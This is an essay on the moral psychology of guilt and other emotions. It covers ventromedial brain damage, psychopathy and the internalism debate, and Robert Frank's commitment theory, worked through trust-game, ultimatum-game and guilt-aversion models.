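*Response to Hypothetical Social Scenarios in Individuals with Traumatic Brain Injury* sets out the neurologist Antonio Damasio's explanation of such cases, the somatic marker hypothesis. Over time, people learn to associate particular situations and their outcomes with the emotions and bodily changes that accompanied them. When a similar situation arises, the ventromedial cortex helps to bring back these signals, or "somatic markers", which push the person towards some options and away from others, whether or not she notices. A finder who once felt wretched after cheating a friend might feel a twinge as she pockets the wallet. Someone without the markers, who in Damasio's phrase is able "to know but not to feel",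 would have only the abstract thought that it is wrong to weigh against the cash in his hand.

Damasio's main test was the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large rewards but carry even larger penalties, and the other two pay less but produce a net gain over time. Healthy players start with the high-reward decks and switch after a few heavy losses, whereas patients with ventromedial damage keep preferring the losing decks.

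Critics doubt that a lack of bodily signals explains the patients' losses. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed a hunch. A year later Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start. Their ventromedial patients then did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that the patients have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. In any case, nobody else's interests are at stake in the task, so we cannot tell from a poor score whether a player has lost a moral motive.

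Economic games come closer. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, had six patients divide money with other people and decide whether to repay their trust. They then fitted a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. For two players, economists usually write such a model as

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other person's. The α term lowers the player's utility when she gets less than the other, which stands for envy, and the β term lowers it when she gets more, which stands for guilt. Suppose she has 10 dollars to divide. If β is 0.2, keeping everything is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her and an even split is worth 5, so she keeps it all. If β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 4, and she shares.

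The patients gave significantly less than the comparison participants and were less trustworthy, and in the model they were insensitive to guilt. They predicted other people's behaviour normally, and their choices were no more erratic than anyone else's, so confusion about the games alone does not explain the results. But "guilt" here is a number, β, that the researchers inferred from choices, so a player who felt guilty and ignored it would get the same low β as one who felt nothing. This measure also differs from guilt aversion, discussed later, which depends on what a person believes others expect of her.

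Money games also can't show why a patient keeps the money. He may care less about the other person, or he may just value money more. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) pointed out this problem in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* and measured physical effort instead. On each trial, a participant could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70 per cent of his maximum strength to earn two to ten. The credits went to him on half the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the rest. The study compared 25 patients with ventromedial damage, a large group for such a rare injury, with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people.

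The ventromedial patients earned as much for themselves as the other groups did. For the stranger, they earned 27 per cent less than the healthy participants and 24 per cent less than the other patients, and they also squeezed less hard. This is good evidence that the injury can weaken a motive to benefit others without weakening self-interest to the same degree. It counts against the view of May and colleagues that these patients have a general problem with decisions rather than a distinctively moral one. However, few people would think it wrong to decline to squeeze a handle for a stranger's bonus, so it is not clear that the patients were acting against their own moral judgement. Damage near the midline was associated with less effort for the stranger, and damage further to the side with relatively more.

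These patients do not have less of every emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that they are more willing than others to approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save several people, which looks like unemotional calculation. They are also more likely to reject an unfair share of money in the ultimatum game, even though rejection leaves both players with nothing, and this looks like anger. Hypothetical dilemmas and games with real money may involve different processes, but a patient whose anger is intact or even excessive is not a clear example of a person without moral emotion.

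The same injury can make people more cooperative. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, healthy players risked less money when a person decided whether to repay them than when a random mechanism did. Patients risked the same amount in both cases, and so trusted people more than the healthy players did. The patients may have lacked the dislike of betrayal that makes others cautious.

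### Whether these patients refute internalism

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that patients with ventromedial damage are counterexamples to internalism. The patients answer moral questions much as other people do but, in her view, are not motivated by their answers. She argues that weakened versions of internalism are trivial and that the patients show any substantive version to be false.

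One objection is that the patients don't believe the moral claims they make. Michael Cholbi suggested that they reason only hypothetically, for example, that if slavery is wrong, then so is selling people. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that nobody could answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" from conditionals alone, because to say yes, a patient must also accept that slavery is wrong. Cholbi also argued that the patients are poor at reading other minds and so may be wrong about their own beliefs. Roskies answers that their difficulty is with other people's emotions, and that they pass standard tests of understanding false beliefs.

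She also proposes a mechanism in which the ventromedial cortex connects moral thinking to the brain systems for emotion and motivation, and damage cuts the connection. On her model, people need this region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, so an adult who suffers the injury keeps his moral knowledge, whereas a young child with the same injury may never acquire it. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories of facts and events but still have their old ones. Since the connection between moral thinking and motivation depends on the brain's wiring, it can fail, so moral belief does not motivate by its nature.

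Kennett and Fine dispute each step of Roskies's argument in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Miller summarizes their main points in a review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*. They doubt that many internalists hold the strong thesis Roskies attacks. They prefer a version about judgements made on the spot, which says that someone who judges that she ought to do something in the circumstances she believes she is in has some motivation to do it, other things being equal. Roskies relied mainly on EVR, but he was reasoning in the third person about what people in general should do. They also think a general impairment in making decisions explains his conduct better than a loss of moral motivation. They conclude that the clinical literature has not produced "a single clear-cut example of the amoralist".

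May and colleagues make a strong point about on-the-spot judgement. In their example, a patient knows that it is impolite to talk about gory injuries at dinner, but may still be unable to tell whether this rules out his funny hiking story. If he tells it, he may never have judged that he shouldn't, so his behaviour doesn't show that such a judgement failed to motivate him.

Roskies answers that Kennett and Fine's version is "exceedingly weak", and cites further studies in which she thinks patients make genuine moral judgements. She also thinks it unrealistic to demand a patient who has lost only moral motivation. A man who has lost interest in his career as well is still unmoved by his duty. She seems right about this, though a patient who had lost only moral motivation would be a more convincing case.

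Because the patients neglect their own interests as well as other people's, Jasser suggests that internalism should cover every judgement about what one ought to do, all things considered, whether the reasons are moral or prudential. But the wider thesis is open to the same objection. If EVR stood at the mirror thinking that he really ought to leave for work, and had no motivation to go, he is a counterexample to both versions, but if he didn't think that, he is a counterexample to neither. To find out, researchers would need to ask patients, at the moment they fail to act, what they think they should do.

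The role of emotion remains unclear whichever side of this dispute is right. On Roskies's model, the injury disconnects moral thinking from both emotion and motivation, so it cannot show that motivation depends on emotion. May and colleagues think the ventromedial cortex is probably a hub where people weigh gut feelings against other considerations, rather than the source of those feelings. If so, damage to it might stop a calm sense of duty from leading to action, just as it stops guilt from doing so.

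The patients' moral judgement may also be abnormal. Discover Magazine describes a study by Liane Young and colleagues in which patients judged attempted murder more acceptable than harming someone by accident, although their other judgements were ordinary. A person who excuses a failed poisoning because nobody died has a somewhat different view of right and wrong, in addition to any lack of motivation to act on it.

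### Psychopathy and knowledge of right and wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by weak guilt and empathy, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Its signs usually appear early in life. Most researchers diagnose it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* gives Hare's usual cut-off as 30 points. Some items concern emotion and dealings with others, such as lack of remorse, shallow feeling and superficial charm. Others concern impulsiveness, irresponsibility and early behavioural problems. High scorers therefore tend to have both weak moral emotions and poor self-control, making it hard to tell which explains their crimes.

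In 1995 James Blair tested whether psychopathic offenders understand the difference between moral rules and conventions. Most people think that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would be fine if the restaurant allowed it, but that hitting the waiter would still be wrong. Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten non-psychopathic ones and found that the psychopathic group largely failed to draw this distinction. He argued that because they lacked empathy and felt no distress at a victim's suffering, they had never learned what makes harm different from bad manners.

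Oddly, though, they erred by treating breaches of etiquette as moral wrongs, rather than by treating violence as a mere breach of etiquette. Inmates who hope for release have a reason to condemn everything, so Eyal Aharoni and colleagues changed the task in 2012. They told 109 offenders that exactly half of the items were moral wrongs, which made blanket condemnation useless. Overall psychopathy scores then did not predict performance. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, and that the part of the checklist that measures weak emotion did predict worse performance. Knowing the size of each category may have helped clever offenders to work out the answers without much moral understanding. The 2012 result therefore removes the best evidence for a gross failure of moral understanding, but a smaller one remains possible.

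Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. One dilemma was about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. All three groups said yes to causing harm more often when it was impersonal, such as flipping a switch, than when it was up close. The groups did not differ significantly (F(2, 69) = 0.21, p = 0.81). They also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. In a stress test, however, the psychopathic offenders showed no significant rise in the hormone cortisol, unlike both other groups.

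The title claims more than these results support. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and on 8 of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, these offenders approved of the harm more often. The study also used a cut-off of 26 instead of 30. The group's reported mean score was 27 with a standard deviation of 8.6, which is impossible if everyone in it reached 26, so either some did not or the figure is wrong. Participants were also asked "Would you X?", and according to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, psychopathic traits affect what people say they would do but not what they judge to be right.

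The study's comparison group of 23 other offenders had normal stress responses and gave normal answers, yet about a third had committed murder and nearly half had committed sexual offences. People with working emotions can evidently know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. So when a psychopathic offender does the same, we cannot assume that his lack of emotion is the reason.

Larger samples suggest that psychopathic people have small deficits in moral judgement. In a 2018 meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement or reasoning. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, which discusses a brain-scanning study of about 250 inmates, describes the evidence as mixed and notes that psychopathic people very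 often judge acts such as theft and charity right or wrong as other people do.

Studies may disagree partly because they ask different questions. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ a little from others, both in what they personally condemn and in what they think society condemns. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without caring about anyone's distress.

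### Other explanations of the same conduct

Poor impulse control could explain much of what psychopathic offenders do. Someone who wants to return the wallet, and would feel bad about keeping it, might still grab the cash before that desire or feeling can stop them. But poor impulse control explains a bar fight better than a fraud that takes months to plan. It also doesn't account well for the behavior of the patients in the effort experiment, who had time to consider each offer and worked as hard as anyone when the reward was their own.

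Another possibility is that psychopathic people do not respond to bad outcomes as other people do. Jasser describes a card game in which the odds slowly worsen. Other players quit, but psychopathic players continue to the end as their winnings disappear. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley had a patient called Chester who kept doing the things that got him confined, though he hated confinement. A lack of guilt cannot explain this, because Haidt's perfectly selfish creature also feels no guilt but would avoid punishment. Chester had trouble acting on his own interests, and the same trouble might have kept him from acting on other people's.

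Poor moral understanding is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from missing emotion. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that psychopathic people can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and use moral language to manipulate others or to fit in. If so, the man who calls theft wrong but keeps the wallet does not understand that wrong as the honest finder does. Missing emotion could still be the root of the problem, because a child who is not upset by others' distress may never learn why it matters. In that case, emotion would help people learn what is wrong but might do little at the moment of choice. Adults who suffer ventromedial damage learned their morals before the injury, so their reduced effort for strangers is harder to attribute to a failure to learn.

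Miller summarises a debate that starts from the claim that autistic people, like psychopaths, lack empathy, although many have strong moral convictions. Jeanette Kennett takes this as support for Kant, since a concern to act on reasons seems to motivate them as empathy motivates others. Victoria McGeer thinks this concern comes from a strong desire for order, which would be a different kind of feeling. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith question the claim that autistic people lack empathy, because some may well have it. Difficulty reading another person's feelings is also different from not caring about them once they are known. An autistic finder who imagines the owner's loss and cares about it has empathic concern, so her honesty would not be evidence that people can be honest without it.

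## How an emotion can bind its owner

A person whose guilt makes her return a lost wallet containing 300 euros ends up poorer than someone who feels no guilt and keeps it. Guilt looks like a handicap in this case, so it is puzzling that most people have it. In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank argued that although acting on guilt or anger often costs people money, having these emotions also changes how others treat them, and the gain from better treatment can exceed the cost.

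Frank started from Thomas Schelling's hostage, who could make a believable promise of silence only by giving the kidnapper proof of a crime of his own. 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a review in Japanese of Frank's first paper on the subject, notes that this method is not always practical. Contracts make promises believable where courts enforce them, and readable code does the same between computer programs, but many promises have no such backing. A hostage who would feel wretched if he broke his word will stay silent even when talking would not hurt him in any other way, and a kidnapper who knows this can safely let the hostage go.

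Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, argued in 1987 that such feelings work when they depend on what the other person has done. Suppose two people act in turn, and each can cooperate or cheat. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. If the second person is selfish, she will answer cooperation by cheating, so the first person cheats too and both get 2. If she is kind whatever he does, he does best by cheating her and getting 6. But suppose she would feel bad enough about cheating a cooperator to outweigh the extra 2 she would get, and would not mind cheating a cheat. Then he gets 4 by cooperating and 2 by cheating, so they both cooperate.

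Frank (1987) asked in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* what tastes would serve people best if tastes developed according to their usefulness. He wrote that a blush may give away a lie, but that where people need trust "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher". He expanded the argument in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. Schelling, Hirshleifer and Frank later contributed to *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment*, a volume edited by Nesse that extends the idea to law, medicine, religion and threats between animals.

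### The trust game

Economists often study promises with the trust game. The economist Matthijs van Veelen describes the situation it represents in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book*, a Cambridge University Press post about his work with Aslıhan Akdeniz. One person has money but no use for it, and another could make it grow. The first can hand over the money, which then doubles, and the second decides how much to give back.

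Suppose Anna has 3 euros and can send Ben all of it or nothing. If she sends it, Ben receives 6 and can return 0, 2, 4 or 6. We can work out what Anna should do by backward induction, which means starting with Ben's choice and reasoning backwards. If Ben cares only about money, he will keep all 6. Anna foresees this and sends nothing, so she keeps her 3 euros and Ben gets none. Both would be better off if she sent the money and he returned 4, leaving her with 4 and him with 2. Ben can promise to return 4, but Anna knows that once he has the money, he will gain by breaking the promise.

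Now suppose that Ben would feel guilty if he returned less than 4. Keeping everything is then worth 6 − g to him, where g is the amount of money that would just make up for the guilt. Returning 4 leaves him with 2 and a clear conscience. He prefers to return it if 6 − g is less than 2, that is, if g is more than 4. Guilt that strong also stops him from returning only 2 euros, because 4 − g is then less than 0. With g set at 5, his options look like this:

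| Ben returns | Anna ends with | Ben keeps | Worth to Ben after guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If Anna knows this about Ben, she sends the money, and both end up richer than if Ben had been selfish. Ben also never feels the guilt, because he does what avoids it. But if she thinks he is selfish, she keeps her 3 euros, and he gains nothing from having a conscience. If she thinks he has a conscience with probability p, and would keep everything if he had none, she can expect 4p euros from sending the money and 3 from keeping it. She should send it only if p is above three quarters.

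In laboratory versions of the game, people in Ben's position do return money to strangers, although theories that assume pure self-interest predict that they will keep it. Some of this may be ordinary generosity. James Cox tested this in 2004 by giving some participants the same sums to divide without anyone having chosen to send them. They still gave some money away, but participants whose partner had trusted them gave more. Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson tested the effect of promises in a game where one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to split it. More people invested when the second player could make a promise first, and the second players mostly kept their promises. These results show that trust and promises affect conduct, but they don't show that guilt is the reason, because a sense of duty worth more than 4 euros to Ben would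 lead him to the same choice.

The woman who finds the wallet resembles Ben, except that nobody decided to trust her with it, so her honesty brings her no additional offer. Frank's theory can explain her behavior only if the disposition that costs her 300 euros here has benefited her on other occasions and she cannot simply switch it off when she has nothing to gain.

### Anger and the ultimatum game

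Guilt makes a promise believable, and anger can do the same for a threat. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has 4 euros to divide and must offer the responder a whole number of euros. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept 1 euro because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer at most 1 euro.

A responder is in a stronger position if an offer of 1 euro would make them so angry that taking it would feel worse than getting nothing. If the proposer can tell, she has to offer 2 euros, an equal split. A responder who was furious at anything below 3 euros would do better still, because the proposer would rather keep 1 euro than be rejected. The total is 4 euros in each of these splits, so the responder's gain is the proposer's loss. The mechanism that makes trust possible between Anna and Ben only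 transfers money here, to the person who is more easily angered.

Commitment through emotion can also serve people who are in the wrong. A mafia boss who burns down any shop that underpays him loses a source of income each time, but his readiness to do it keeps the other shopkeepers paying. This kind of commitment favours whatever disposition makes other people behave in ways that benefit its owner, which includes honesty in some situations and extortion in others.

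Real responders do reject low offers, and they seem to be reacting to the person making them. Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders reject fewer unequal splits when a computer generates them. Armin Falk and colleagues found that people are also more willing to accept an unequal offer when the proposer's only alternative was even worse for them. A simple dislike of having less than someone else would not explain either result, because the responder is offered the same share either way. But if anger exists to influence proposers, it makes sense that people feel less of it towards a proposer who had no better choice.

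The same argument applies to nuclear deterrence, according to a 1989 review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books. Retaliating after a first strike does a country no good, so an enemy who expects it to act only in its own interest has nothing to fear. The threat works only if the enemy thinks the survivors might take revenge anyway. The reviewer adds that a desire for vengeance helps ensure that offences are punished, even though most punishment costs society more than the offence did. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that, in everyday life, people are less likely to cheat someone they expect to lose his temper and attack them, whatever the consequences for himself.

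When Ben's guilt wins Anna's trust, he has to give her 4 euros, but an angry person whose threat works does not have to carry it out. He loses something only when the threat fails, and then he may lose a great deal. 鵜野 mentions families who cannot stop a feud even though they know it will ruin them. Anger also drives away people who are free to leave. Anna would choose the more guilt-prone of two possible partners, but a proposer would rather deal with the more easygoing of two responders. A hot temper is therefore most useful against people who cannot choose to deal with someone else.

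### Frank's argument and the survival of honest people

Frank wants to show that honest people can do well enough to survive among people who cheat whenever it pays. His argument has four main premises:

1. People often face commitment problems that neither supervision nor the threat of punishment can solve.
2. Emotions change how the options feel, so that a person comes to prefer the act that pays less.
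3. Other people can tell, with better than chance accuracy, who has these emotions.
4. People who show the signs of the emotions but would cheat anyway do not take over.

The first premise is easiest to support for people who plan and work together. Prospect retells Frank's example of two restaurant partners, either of whom could cheat the other. Watching a partner all day takes a lot of time and effort, and some kinds of cheating leave no trace. Van Veelen thinks that humans face such problems more often than other animals because they live by long joint projects. Even neighbours who meet every day may have a chance to betray each other over something very valuable only once in many years, and a person tempted by that chance has little to fear from losing the next one. This is a reply to the common objection that our ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again, so ordinary tit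 for tat was enough to keep them honest.

Krajbich and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage were less trustworthy in money games than other people, which gives the second premise some support. The third and fourth premises are more doubtful, and Frank's models show why they matter.

In a simple model with the payoffs from Hirshleifer's kind of game, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 6 while the cooperator earns 0. Suppose a share h of the population cooperates. If nobody can tell the types apart and people pair up at random, a cooperator earns 4h on average, while a defector earns 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h. Defectors always average 2 more, so cooperators die out. If everyone could tell the types apart at a glance, cooperators would pair up and earn 4 each, defectors would be left with one another and earn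 2 each, and defectors would die out.

Suppose instead that a cooperator can pay 1 to scrutinise possible partners and find another cooperator. She then earns 4 − 1 = 3. Without scrutiny she earns 4h on average, where h is the share of cooperators, so scrutiny is worth paying for only if h is below 75 per cent. Below that level, cooperators scrutinise and earn 3 while defectors earn 2, so the share of cooperators grows. Above it, cooperators stop scrutinising and earn between 3 and 4, but defectors now meet them freely and earn more than 5, so the share of cooperators shrinks. The population therefore settles at around 75 per cent cooperators.

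If scrutiny costs c, with c below 2, the population is in balance when the share of cooperators is 1 − c/4. A cost of 0.4 gives 90 per cent cooperators and a cost of 1.6 gives 60 per cent. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* draws the same general conclusion, that costlier detection leaves more defectors in a society. At a cost of 2, a cooperator who checks her partners earns no more than a defector paired with another defector, so honesty has no advantage. In this model, defectors survive because some cooperators don't check their partners, and their presence gives cooperators a reason to check.

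This version assumes that scrutiny never fails. In his 1987 paper, Frank let people read each other imperfectly. 鵜野 works through a case in which each person gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice or a look, that depends partly on character and partly on chance. Honest people have an average signal of 3 and dishonest people an average of 2, and nobody's signal is more than 2 away from the average for their type. Anyone above 4 must therefore be honest, and anyone below 1 must be dishonest. In between, the chance that someone with signal S is honest is

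P(honest | S) = h·f_H(S) / [h·f_H(S) + (1 − h)·f_D(S)]

where f_H(S) and f_D(S) measure how common the signal S is among honest and dishonest people. A signal of 3.5, for example, means a 63 per cent chance of honesty if 30 per cent of the population is honest, and a 90 per cent chance if 70 per cent is. People should be readier to trust the same face in a more honest society.

The payoffs in this case are 4 for cheating an honest partner, 3 for mutual honesty, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for being the victim. People can also choose a limited partnership that requires no trust and has a payoff of 2. If p is the probability that the other person is honest, an honest person's expected payoff from a full partnership is 3p + 1(1 − p), so they should risk it if p is at least 1/2. Since everyone wants a partner with a strong signal of honesty, people end up with partners whose signals are about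 as strong as their own.

When honest people are very rare, they can trust only those with signals above 4, which about 14 per cent of honest people have. These people earn 3 with each other and everyone else earns 2, so honest people average about 2.14 and dishonest people 2. Honesty can therefore spread. When almost everyone is honest, people trust anyone with a signal above 1, including about 86 per cent of dishonest people. The dishonest people who are trusted earn 4 by cheating, which brings the average for dishonest people to about 3.7, compared with 3 for honest people. Each type does better when it is rare, so natural selection tends to preserve a mixture of both.

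### Whether people can tell who will cooperate

Researchers can test the third premise by letting strangers talk and then asking them to predict each other's choices. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published such an experiment in 1993. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher accept that people predict their partners' behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance if they have met face to face and had the chance to make promises.

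But *Altruists with Green Beards* argues that this does not support Frank. It says choices in the game are predictable because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other person to. In the experiments it describes, selfish people earned more than conditional cooperators. If income stands for evolutionary success, selection would still have favoured the selfish, even though people could detect cooperators.

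This is a serious problem for Frank by his own standard. His reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (Frank, 2005), restates his earlier rule that economists may add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it does not hamper people in competing for resources. Predicting others' honesty only a little better than chance may not be enough to meet this rule. In the trust game above, Anna can expect to lose by sending her money unless she is more than 75 per cent sure of Ben. But an experiment may leave out some of the benefits of honesty. If the experimenter assigns the partners, honest people cannot seek each other out, and an hour in a laboratory is too short for anyone to benefit from being chosen repeatedly. The findings weaken the claim that visible emotion makes honesty profitable among strangers, but they are weaker evidence about people who can pick their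 partners over months or years.

Similar evidence exists for anger. In 2018 Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues showed people photographs of players taken before an ultimatum game, and the viewers guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. People can also learn about someone's temper from past behavior. When Fehr and Fischbacher let proposers see what responders had accepted in the past, responders held out for larger shares than when their choices stayed hidden. Some were evidently building a reputation for toughness. Yet many rejected low offers even when doing so could not help their reputation, as one would expect if some of the toughness was real.

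Besides expressions, the way a person decides to help may be a clue to her trustworthiness. *Cooperating Without Looking* proposes that we trust people more when they help without first considering how much it will demand of them. If a friend asks how heavy the sofa is before agreeing to help with a move, we may suspect that he would refuse if it were too heavy. A friend who agrees at once gives up the chance to back out if the sofa is heavy, and so seems safer to rely on. The same idea might explain why people respect those who act on principle and dislike politicians who change their positions. If so, a person could show that she is trustworthy by how she decides, even if she felt very little. This would help a dutiful person as much as an emotional one, so it supports the general theory of commitment more than the special role of emotion.

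### The problem of mimics

If looking honest attracts good partners, someone who looks honest and cheats does best. Biologists know this problem from Richard Dawkins's thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene could spread because the help goes to other carriers. But a mutant with the beard and no urge to help would receive help without giving any, and its descendants would gradually replace the helpers.

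Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, shows that the formal model in Frank's 1987 paper avoids this result by assumption. Two kinds of character and two kinds of inherited signal make four possible types of person. The model includes cooperators with the cooperators' signal and defectors with the defectors' signal. It leaves out defectors who inherit the cooperators' signal, and adding them drives cooperation to extinction. In the version with imperfect signals, some defectors do look honest, but only by luck, and their children do not inherit that appearance.

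Frank replied that honest signals may be too complicated for defectors to copy well. He compared them to the wing pattern of the monarch butterfly, which warns birds that the monarch is poisonous. The viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern without the poison, yet the two have long coexisted, apparently because the imitation is imperfect and examining every butterfly takes birds considerable effort. Koliofotis reports an effective answer by the philosophers Heath and Rioux, who point out that a human mimic would not have to copy the signal from scratch. She could descend from honest people, inherit their blush and lose only the tendency to cooperate.

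Frank also suggested that honest people might stay ahead of mimics by changing the signal. But someone born with a new signal gains nothing from it until someone else recognises it, whereas the first mimic of an established signal benefits immediately. In computer models with changing signals, cooperation tends to flourish only briefly between long periods of selfishness, unless the modellers add another way to bring cooperators together.

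Koliofotis offers a better reply. On his account, an emotion such as sympathy causes both the cooperation and the visible sign:

cooperation ← emotion → sign

A mutation that removes cooperation by weakening the emotion also weakens the emotion's sign, and people can see the difference. He calls this a red-beard explanation because the emotion itself evolves, rather than a separate link between a marker and a behaviour. A mutation that removed the emotion, its sign and the cooperation together would spare its carrier the sacrifices of cooperating, but the carrier would also lose the benefits of being trusted.

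This reply works against mutations that act on the emotion itself, but less well against changes that come later, between the emotion and the act. A man may feel real sympathy for a customer, look sympathetic, and overcharge him anyway because he wants the money more. Koliofotis considers the possibility that separate mechanisms produce the sign and the cooperation, and answers that they probably share parts, so a change to one may alter the other. That makes it harder for natural selection to separate them, but some people may still have one without the other. The study by Cima and colleagues included offenders with normal stress responses, which suggests that working emotions do not guarantee good conduct.

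Collins worries that emotions are not very hard to fake, since many psychopathic people appear trustworthy when they are not. He suggests that cheats may remain uncommon because they are eventually found out and lose later opportunities through their bad reputation. In that case, reputation would explain much of what Frank attributes to visible emotion. Collins also points out that people adjust their behaviour to their chances of being caught, so they sometimes stay honest out of calculation rather than guilt.

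Frank's theory requires only that signs of emotion stay informative enough to be worth checking, even if some people fake them. His own models predict that honest and dishonest people will coexist. Signs this informative seem plausible among people who know each other fairly well, because they can combine what they see in a face with memory and what others tell them. They are much less certain between two strangers who meet once, which is the situation where the theory was supposed to explain the most.

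### What the person with the emotion wants

Kauppinen warns against confusing a trait's adaptive purpose with its owner's purposes, and the warning applies to guilt as well. Ben may have a conscience because being trusted is advantageous, but when he chooses, the thought of letting Anna down motivates him.

The New York Review of Books criticizes Frank for arguing sometimes that material benefit matters less as a motive than economists think, and at other times that unselfish people gain materially by an indirect route. The reviewer is right that these are different claims, but both can be true, and Frank's theory works best if they are. If Ben returned Anna's money only as an investment in his reputation, he would keep it whenever the sum was large enough or nobody would hear of it. A partner who understood this would not trust him in those cases, so Ben can get the full benefit of being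 trustworthy only if he cares about something besides that benefit.

Friendship has the same feature. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of getting 3 or 0. If only one gets 3, he can help the other, and both then have 2. Helping leaves him 1 worse off at that point, so a selfish person would refuse. But each friend averages 1.75 if both always help, and only 1.5 if neither does. People therefore benefit from having a friend who would help, and from being able to tell real affection from an act. This may also explain why people help a friend who will never be able to repay them, on the grounds that "you would have done the same for me".

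Moral rules may bind people in a similar way. Many people experience a norm against theft as a demand that comes from outside them and applies to everybody, whatever they want. Khan argues in *A commitment account of norm externalisation* that this experience helps cooperative people deal with one another through commitment. But someone who obeys the norm may be thinking only that theft is wrong, and not about this benefit.

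A disposition that benefits people on average can still be disastrous for a particular person. In 1982 three television technicians in Manhattan, Leo Kuranski, Robert Schulze and Edward Benford, tried to save Margaret Barbera from a gunman, who shot all three men dead. The New York Review of Books contrasts their deaths with Frank's claim that unselfishness is rewarded. Their case makes it hard to believe that they were acting for the reward, though it does not refute a claim about averages.

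## Guilt as a guard against temptation

If Ben keeps the money that Anna trusted him with, he may feel guilty that evening and pay her back the next day. This guilt prompts him to make amends, but it comes too late to stop him from keeping the money in the first place. Anticipated guilt might stop him. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone who never thinks ahead may cheat his friends repeatedly and be sincerely sorry each time.

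Anticipated guilt is hard to study because a person who acts on it never feels the guilt. Someone who returns a lost wallet to avoid feeling guilty, for example, has no guilt to report afterwards. Economists have therefore tried to infer anticipated guilt from people's choices, which requires a theory of what people expect to feel guilty about.

### Letting other people down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, assume that people feel guilty when their own choices leave someone with less than she expected. For two people, the simplest version of their model is

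U = m − θ·max(E − r, 0)

where m is the money Ben keeps, r is the money Anna gets, E is the amount he believes she expects, and θ is his sensitivity to guilt. Economists call this preference guilt aversion. Unlike the dislike of being ahead that Krajbich and colleagues measured, it depends on what Ben thinks Anna expects.

Suppose Ben holds 6 euros and believes Anna expects 4 back. If he keeps everything, he lets her down by 4, so the outcome is worth 6 − 4θ to him, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt. If he returns 4, he has 2 euros and no guilt. He will return 4 only if 2 ≥ 6 − 4θ, which means θ must be at least 1. The table gives the value of each choice to him at three levels of sensitivity.

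| Ben returns | Shortfall for Anna | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each euro that Ben returns, up to 4, costs him 1 and reduces his guilt by θ. He therefore keeps everything if θ is below 1 and returns 4 euros if it is above 1. If θ is exactly 1, he is indifferent between the two.

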